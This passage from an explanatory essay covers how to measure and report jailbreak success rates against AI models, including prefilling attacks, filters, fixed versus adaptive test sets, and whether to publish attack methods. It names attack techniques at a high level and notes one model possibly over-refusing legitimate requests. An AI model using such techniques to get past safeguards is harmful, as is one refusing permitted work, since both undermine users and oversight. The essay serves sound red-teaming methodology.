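| Adapted template, 1 attempt | 23% | Better wording beats repeating old prompts | Other kinds of secret are equally exposed |
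| Adapted template, 100 rewrites, replies hidden | 48% | Rewriting and extra tries help | Feedback from the assistant helps |
| Adapted template, 100 rewrites, replies visible | 62% | Feedback adds 14 points at this budget | No attack would exceed 62% |
| Adapted template with prefilling, 1 attempt | 79% | Prefilling defeats most refusals | The assistant is as weak without prefilling |

The 2% rate comes from 4 successes in 200, so even for these prompts the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. The tests that produced the 2% and 62% rates differed in wording, number of attempts and use of feedback. Reporting only those two rates could lead readers to attribute the whole difference to adaptation, but the intermediate tests show that feedback accounts for a fairly small part of it.

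The judge also makes mistakes. In the prefilling test it counted 158 replies as spoilers and 42 as failures. Two people read 40 of the first group and find that 36 name the right murderer. They read 20 of the second group and find 2 spoilers that the judge missed. The corrected number of successes is

158 × 36/40 + 42 × 2/20 ≈ 146

which lowers the ASR from 79% to about 73%. With samples this small, the corrected figure is still rough.

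Next, the tester switches on a filter that checks the assistant's answers, and the same prefills succeed on only 9% of novels. The report can conclude that the filter stops attacks that weren't designed to get past it. To conclude more than that, the tester has to adapt the attack to the filter and run it again. Finally, a person spends nine hours attacking the complete system and finds one wrapper that works on 170 novels. This may be the most important result for the bookshop, because any customer could copy the wrapper.

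### What fixed sets are good for

A fixed set of prompts is well suited to catching regressions, meaning old weaknesses that return when a developer updates a model. Both versions get the same prompts, so a difference in results can't be due to the attacker's skill. The confidence intervals for OpenAI's static test imply roughly 400 prompts in each category, few enough for a developer to rerun after every change to the training. Anyone with the prompts and the same model can repeat the test, which makes it easier to reproduce than most adaptive attacks.

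Fixed sets of prompts can also be used to compare models, provided nobody built the set to beat one of them. When OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it ran the prompts from Astra's static test on both. This comparison is fairer than the one with GPT-5.6 Sol because the attackers had targeted earlier models. Luna refused 87.5% of the cybersecurity attacks and GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too.

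Test sets become less useful as developers train on similar prompts or block well-known ones. OpenAI dropped two of its prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them. A developer can keep a set useful by adding each new jailbreak that adaptive attackers find and by keeping part of the set private.

### When no attack works

A test measures the attack as well as the model. If ASR*(n) is the success rate of the best possible attack within n attempts, any attack A that a tester actually runs satisfies

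ASR_A(n) ≤ ASR*(n)

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack only sets a lower limit of zero on what a better attack could achieve, so it gives no information about whether a better attack would succeed.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate of the same attacks would be below about 2.3%, at 95% confidence, but this limit doesn't apply to other attacks. In a more general Gray Swan test, attacks on the same model had a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Both results are good, but the headline overstates them.

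When an attack fails, a tester can learn more by running it on an undefended model. If it fails there too, the attack is probably just weak. If it succeeds there, the defended model may still not be robust, since the attack that R2D2 mostly resisted had worked on nearly every other open-weight model.

Effort figures help because they turn "no jailbreak found" into a claim about how hard people looked. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version of Anthropic's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. If attackers found such jailbreaks at a constant average rate, then at 95% confidence that rate would be below

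3 / 1,700

per hour, or about one in 570 hours. The assumption is generous to the defence. Attackers learn from each other, and one new technique can cut hours of work to minutes.

Reporting an attack's dollar cost, number of queries or computing time allows similar comparisons, and a company can weigh these figures against what the attack would be worth to a criminal. But OpenAI notes that better attack methods achieve more with the same amount of computing, so 200,000 GPU-hours in one year may be a weaker test than the same number a year later. A single figure can also hide large differences between kinds of harm, such as 5 hours versus 10 minutes in Davies's results.

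### Whether to publish adaptive attacks

The main argument against publishing is that a working prompt helps people who could never have found it themselves. Publishing the method may be worse, since an algorithm can produce new jailbreaks after the old ones stop working. OpenAI acts on this concern by keeping a fuller report on Astra's safeguards internal and leaving details that could help attackers out of the public version. The New York Times, whose article The Star carried, agreed not to name the system that had given instructions for a lethal mixture.

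Researchers can reply that secrecy protects weak defences as well as users. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had published attack success rates near zero, and without the published re-tests, people choosing a defence would still be relying on those figures. Other developers also need the method to check their own models. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which it described as an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The institute is a government body with good reasons for caution, and it evidently thought the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks.

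Researchers can resolve much of the disagreement by separating the finding from the working attack. They can tell the developer first, then publish an outline of the algorithm, the access it needs, the budget and the success rates. They can share the exact prompts privately with developers and trusted testers. But outsiders then can't fully reproduce the result, which is a real loss, and a skilled attacker may still rebuild the attack from the outline.

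This compromise works best for hosted services, where the developer can fix a weakness before publication. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so delaying publication helps less. Publication may also do less additional harm for open-weight models, at least popular ones, because copies with the refusals removed are often already available.
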